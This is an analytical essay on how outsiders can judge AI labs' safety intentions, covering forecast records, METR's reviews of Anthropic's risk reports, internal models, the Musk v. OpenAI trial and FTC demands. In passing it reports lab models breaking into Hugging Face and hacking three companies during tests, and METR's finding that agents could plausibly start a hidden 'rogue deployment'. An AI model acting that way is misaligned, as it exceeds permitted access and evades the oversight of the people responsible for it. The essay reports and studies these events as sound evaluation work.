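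The two chief executives gave their own warnings that month, in essays and at the United Nations. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, discussed what they had to gain, pointing to the coming midterm elections and share sales. It also reported that the labs had used Coxon's post to highlight their own safety work. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the focus on existential risk pushed aside existing dangers, such as the military use of AI. Merchant (2026) argued in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* that the narrative left both labs "poised for maximal profit".

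Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, which reasonably answers the charge that it invented its concern for the share sale, but a company can also pursue a profitable strategy for that long. OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training, which was stronger evidence of sincerity because it required a greater sacrifice. The warnings also drew political attacks. President Trump called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX", and his adviser David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". A lab that wanted only to please the White House would have kept quiet, but a lab could also have issued warnings to win over voters.

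Two left-wing American magazines reached opposite conclusions within two days of each other. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) dismissed the warnings as a demand for investment and a distraction from the damage AI already does. A reader could share Jacobin's suspicion of the labs and still support the regulation Futrelle calls for.

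The participants disagreed less about belief than the tone of the debate suggested:

| Observer | Do insiders believe the warning? | Do the labs gain from it? | Is the danger real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Some do | Yes | Not extinction by 2030 |
| Bender and colleagues | A subculture does | Yes | The evidence is thin or nonexistent |
| Serazio | Leaves it open | Yes | It can be |
| Hubinger | Yes | Not addressed | More than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade |

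### Whose forecasts came true

Past forecasts show whose judgement has held up, whatever the forecasters' motives. Todd compared predictions about AI with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in forecasting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though in Todd's view only by a little.

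| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Top FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026 |

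Todd expected more than most people did, but his numbers were still too low. Mollick gives another example in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. He says that only about 2.5% of superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that models from both Google and OpenAI won it.

The phrase "only a little" could mislead. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take between six and 18 months, which is up to three times as long. A delay of that size matters much more to a manager deciding when to reorganise a department than to a government choosing between preparing now and preparing in the 2050s.

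Stricter scoring can make the same leaders look worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by early September and counted one as correct. Three of the four misses came from Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Five forecasts is a tiny sample, and the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing ones. The standards also differ, since a prediction that comes true eight months late fails a strict deadline test, but Todd could treat it as slightly optimistic.

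Other forecasters were not always far off. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the median forecasts from a survey about 2025 with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, the forecast was 20 points too low. The typical respondent did fairly well over a single year, and the larger errors were underestimates. The most dramatic failures in Todd's comparison involve longer periods or unsolved mathematics.

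The sceptics' record matters too. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in September that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI" and that many key innovations are still missing. He may be right, but confident statements about what AI can't do have often turned out wrong lately, as Marcus's did about mathematics. The same results weaken Bender's description of the labs' claims of power as unsubstantiated, but not her arguments about discrimination or surveillance, since AI can contribute to wrongful arrests without being superintelligent.

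### Why accuracy doesn't prove sincerity

The leaders' record is a good reason to prepare for the progress they predict. They see unreleased models, know their own budgets and can direct staff towards the milestones they have announced. But a good record doesn't show that they believed their predictions. Suppose a chief executive privately expects a model to score 50% on a test by the end of the year, tells investors 90%, and the model scores 94%. His public forecast would look accurate, even though he had misled his investors about what he expected.

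Accurate predictions about progress are even weaker evidence that a leader is sincere about safety. FrontierMath scores and revenue don't measure whether a lab can control its models or would give up sales to protect outsiders. A leader who talks about safety only for publicity could still predict every new capability correctly, and getting every date wrong wouldn't show that a leader doesn't care about safety.

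The passage of time can't easily settle the forecasts of extinction either. If a worried insider puts the risk over a decade at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, the chance of getting through the decade is 90% on the insider's estimate and 99.9% on the sceptic's. A decade without catastrophe is only 1.11 times as likely on the sceptic's estimate, so it should barely move someone who was undecided between them.

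Labs could make shorter-term safety forecasts that outsiders can score. For instance, a lab could predict how many times its models will get around access restrictions in the next six months and let an independent auditor count. A lab whose forecasts proved accurate would show that it understands how its models fail, though it might still release them despite those failures.

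## What outside observers cannot see

Even a sincere statement from Sam Altman or Dario Amodei would not settle what OpenAI or Anthropic will do, because a chief executive is only one of the people who decide. A lab's founders, directors, safety researchers and sales staff may want different things, and most of what they write to each other stays private. Courts, regulators and evaluators with inside access sometimes obtain part of it.

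### Whose intention it is

Suppose a company releases a model that a sales manager had already promised to customers, although a safety researcher wanted to delay it. The company may have intended to take the risk, or the sales manager may just have won an argument. In their philosophy book *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a way to tell the difference. They hold that an agent acts on its beliefs to pursue its aims. An organisation qualifies if its procedures produce reasonably consistent beliefs and aims, and if it can notice and repair contradictions among them, whereas a crowd leaving a stadium doesn't qualify, even if everyone in it wants to get home.

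List and Pettit also explain why an observer can't find out what a company intends just by counting its members' opinions. Suppose three directors agree to pause training if and only if a model is dangerous and the company's safeguards are inadequate.

| | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Should the company pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
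| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for pausing and a majority rejects the pause. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that a voting rule will sometimes give contradictory or incomplete answers if it allows any consistent set of opinions, counts everyone equally and treats every question the same way. The board therefore needs another procedure. If it votes only on the two reasons and accepts what follows from them, the company will pause, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

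Observers should find out how a lab makes its decisions. If OpenAI's chief executive orders a pause under its Preparedness Framework, that is an act of OpenAI, while a researcher's post calling for a pause is not. Decision procedures can also break down. For a few days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, OpenAI may have had no intention about who should lead it, because the board had the formal power to decide but could not make its decision hold.

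Some philosophers deny that groups have intentions of their own. Kirk Ludwig, for instance, argues that we can translate statements about what an organisation intends into statements about what its members intend and do. Whether or not they are right, one executive's email is weak evidence about a company until someone shows that it led to a decision.

### What inside access has changed

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report covering February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. It had not noticed the gap earlier, so even full access to its staff's opinions would not have revealed it.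 Anthropic presumably meant the classifiers to work, which is a reason not to treat every failure as evidence of what a lab wants.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's misalignment rating using Anthropic's internal version. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

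A reader of the public report could therefore have been right about the level of risk but wrong about how long it would stay low. If the risk is low because models are weak, it will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. But the review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on a document Anthropic had written, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after it read their draft.

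*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In public, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The difference matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that could compress two years of earlier progress into one.

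METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, so it wasn't false, but it made a close call look like a clear no. The lab might have cut the uncertainty to avoid alarm, or an editor might have cut it to shorten the sentence. The drafts and the comments on them would help show which it was.

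Outsiders with access can also find that a lab has reached a sound conclusion for poor reasons. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. But it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

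METR saw much more in the autumn, when the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The figure was 1.9 using a benchmark index alone, or 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

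Most readers can't check the main estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is credible, since a lab that wants the industry to slow down shouldn't publish details that could speed it up, but a lab that cared only about its lead would redact the same details.

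Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that this would let outside scientists judge the evaluators as well as the labs, and make it harder for labs to choose overly friendly evaluators. She also thinks the labs' safety claims are mostly too imprecise to verify, so investigators should start by producing better evidence.

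Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it will give evaluators deep access instead. Under the new terms, six METR researchers have company laptops and office space. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto their publications. It can require redactions only in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

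### Models in use inside the labs

Outside researchers mostly test models that a lab has released, but the lab's own staff may have been using a stronger one for months. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at GovAI, discussed this at a briefing in Washington on 29 September (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). Chan said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this might have contributed to some of the year's incidents, but he didn't say which ones.

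OpenAI had already admitted that it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards during the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic had also admitted that its models were running without the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies. Switching off safeguards for a test can be sensible, because testers learn little about a model's ability to break into systems if it refuses to try. But the labs then have to contain the model by other means, and in these cases they failed.

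Chan concluded that the tests labs publish before a release may not represent how the labs have used the model. A lab could publish an accurate system card for a product while its own engineers ran the same model with fewer protections. A reader who looked only at the product would then overestimate the lab's caution. Chan and Manning are unlikely to be hostile to the labs, since OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder recently co-authored a paper with them.

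In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR describes having access that spring to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. None of the companies would have wanted that, so internal access can reveal dangers that no study of a lab's intentions would predict.

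### Evidence that courts and regulators compel

A court can order a company to hand over documents it would rather keep private, including messages their senders never expected a stranger to read. In Musk v. OpenAI, the jury heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses and received hundreds of exhibits, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. The exhibits included emails, diary entries and embarrassing text messages (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

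Fortune explains that the court had to consider whether Altman's and Greg Brockman's private communications with Musk around OpenAI's founding had created a charitable trust, and whether the two men had later violated it. A ruling on that question would have been an unusually direct test of a lab's founding intentions, but the court never made one because Musk had missed the deadline for suing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

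Musk's dispute with OpenAI brought out private messages that outsiders can compare with public statements from the same weeks. When OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. On 2 January 2016, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup". OpenAI released the exchange in March 2024 to answer Musk's accusations.

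Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term because it helped with recruitment. The launch announcement was therefore consistent with the email, but anyone who thought openness was a permanent aim had misjudged at least two of the founders. The email doesn't establish what OpenAI intended as an organisation, since two people agreeing by email is not a board decision. OpenAI also had an interest in releasing this exchange because it made Musk's complaint about secrecy look inconsistent.

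Sworn testimony has a similar weakness. UNB reports that the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley cited concerns about Altman's truthfulness. Witnesses risk prosecution if they lie under oath, which gives observers some reason to believe them. But both had sat on the board that dismissed Altman, so they had a reputation to defend, and the court did not rule on whether they were right. OpenAI's lawyers also questioned Musk's motives, arguing that he was trying to slow a competitor, which he denied, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

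Regulators can demand documents before anyone has sued. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission had sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Sends Civil Investigative Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing one unnamed source, reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Curi (2026) also reported, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that on 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

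An investigator who has both a company's marketing and its incident records can compare what the company told customers with what its staff knew at the time. Outside researchers can't make this comparison. They may not learn the result either, because the Commission normally keeps such material confidential unless it brings a case.

The Commission's demands are requests for evidence in an investigation of possible consumer-protection violations, not findings that either company broke the law. Even a ruling against a lab might reveal little about its intentions, because liability under American consumer-protection law generally depends on whether a claim was likely to mislead people, often regardless of whether the company meant to deceive them. Internal documents made public in such a case could be more informative than the ruling.

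### The observers' own interests

Labs can influence what people write about them by deciding who gets access, because a reviewer who hopes for early access to the next model has a reason to be kind. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick (2026) discloses that he had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable and calls it "a very real leap". He tested it on everything except computer security, which its guardrails blocked, so his review covers the model's usefulness much better than the danger that had worried people most. But he also describes the experience as unnerving and notes how little he could see of the choices the model made.

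SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR takes no cash from labs but accepts free credit for using their models. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. It has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and it can stay only as long as Anthropic wants it to.

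SE Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. SE Gyges suspects everyone expected the money to reach METR but concedes this is unproven.

An accounting firm with ties like these might have to decline an audit. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, but METR can't do this work without access that Anthropic controls. Still, METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and contradicted the company on whether a threshold had been crossed. A shared outlook may be a bigger problem than favouritism. People who work and socialise with lab researchers probably agree with them about which dangers matter, so they may investigate loss of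 control thoroughly and give less attention to discrimination or copyright.

Other interests push observers to be too harsh. Advocacy groups raise money by pointing to problems, and a scholar who finds nothing remarkable in a lab's documents has less to publish. Observers without access may also assume the worst about what they can't see. Former employees know more than other outsiders, but their bias is harder to predict because some have grievances and others still own shares that would lose value if the company did badly.

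Reading only English biases observers against labs outside the English-speaking world. Wilfley and colleagues studied English texts from American companies, as did De and colleagues. An observer who took the same approach to DeepSeek or Alibaba could wrongly conclude that the company had published nothing on a subject it covers in Chinese. Translation wouldn't entirely solve the problem. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a count of "safety" in a translated text would partly measure the translator's choices. Reading only English can also protect a lab, because observers miss statements to its domestic audience that would embarrass it abroad.

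### Whether outsiders can know a lab's intentions

A sceptic could argue that outsiders can never know what a lab intends, because every public act is compatible with several intentions and anyone who distrusts a lab can find a selfish motive for whatever it does next. An argument in October 2026 between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, gives this view some support. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the lists of evidence that each side offered.

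Calvin's nine items included Anthropic's computing deals worth $500 billion, the removal of its promise to pause, and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei replied with examples of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as supporting California's SB 53, delaying Claude Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He acknowledged that people could suggest ulterior motives for each. He also argued that much of what Calvin criticised followed from Anthropic's long-standing strategy of staying at the frontier so that its safety practices put pressure on everyone else.

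Courts nevertheless decide what people intended all the time. In Edgington v Fitzmaurice, an English case from 1885, a company's directors issued a prospectus stating that they wanted a loan to improve the business. They actually wanted it to pay off pressing debts, and the court held them liable for deceit. Lord Justice Bowen wrote that the state of a man's mind "is as much a fact as the state of his digestion", though he admitted that it was very difficult to prove. A civil court only has to find that one account is more likely than not. If the sceptic's argument were sound, we also couldn't know what our colleagues intend.

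The court in 1885 could examine the company's finances and question its directors, but people who read a lab's blog can't do either. Historians often have whole archives and still disagree about intentions. In 1961 Fritz Fischer used German government papers to argue that Germany had pursued expansionist aims in the First World War and bore much of the responsibility for starting it. One of his main documents was a list of war aims from September 1914. Critics objected that a list written a month after the fighting began could not prove what the government had wanted beforehand.

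Labs' documents raise the same difficulty, so an observer needs records from the time of a decision or earlier. An explanation Anthropic wrote after delaying Mythos is weaker evidence than a memo from the week it decided to. The observer also needs to know whether the memo's writers had the authority to decide, and what other options they had. Mowshowitz thinks that in several of the cases on Amodei's list, other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's decision, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. If so, those cases reveal less about Anthropic's values than what it gave up would suggest.

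Finally, the inference only works with decisions for which the competing explanations predict different choices. Any ambitious lab would sign large computing deals, so these can't show whether Calvin or Amodei is right. A safeguard would be a better test if it was expensive, customers never noticed it and rivals had no reason to copy it. A lab that wanted only revenue and a good reputation would let it lapse, while one that cared about the harm would keep paying for it. METR's researchers have company laptops, so they have some chance of finding out whether Anthropic keeps such safeguards or lets them lapse.
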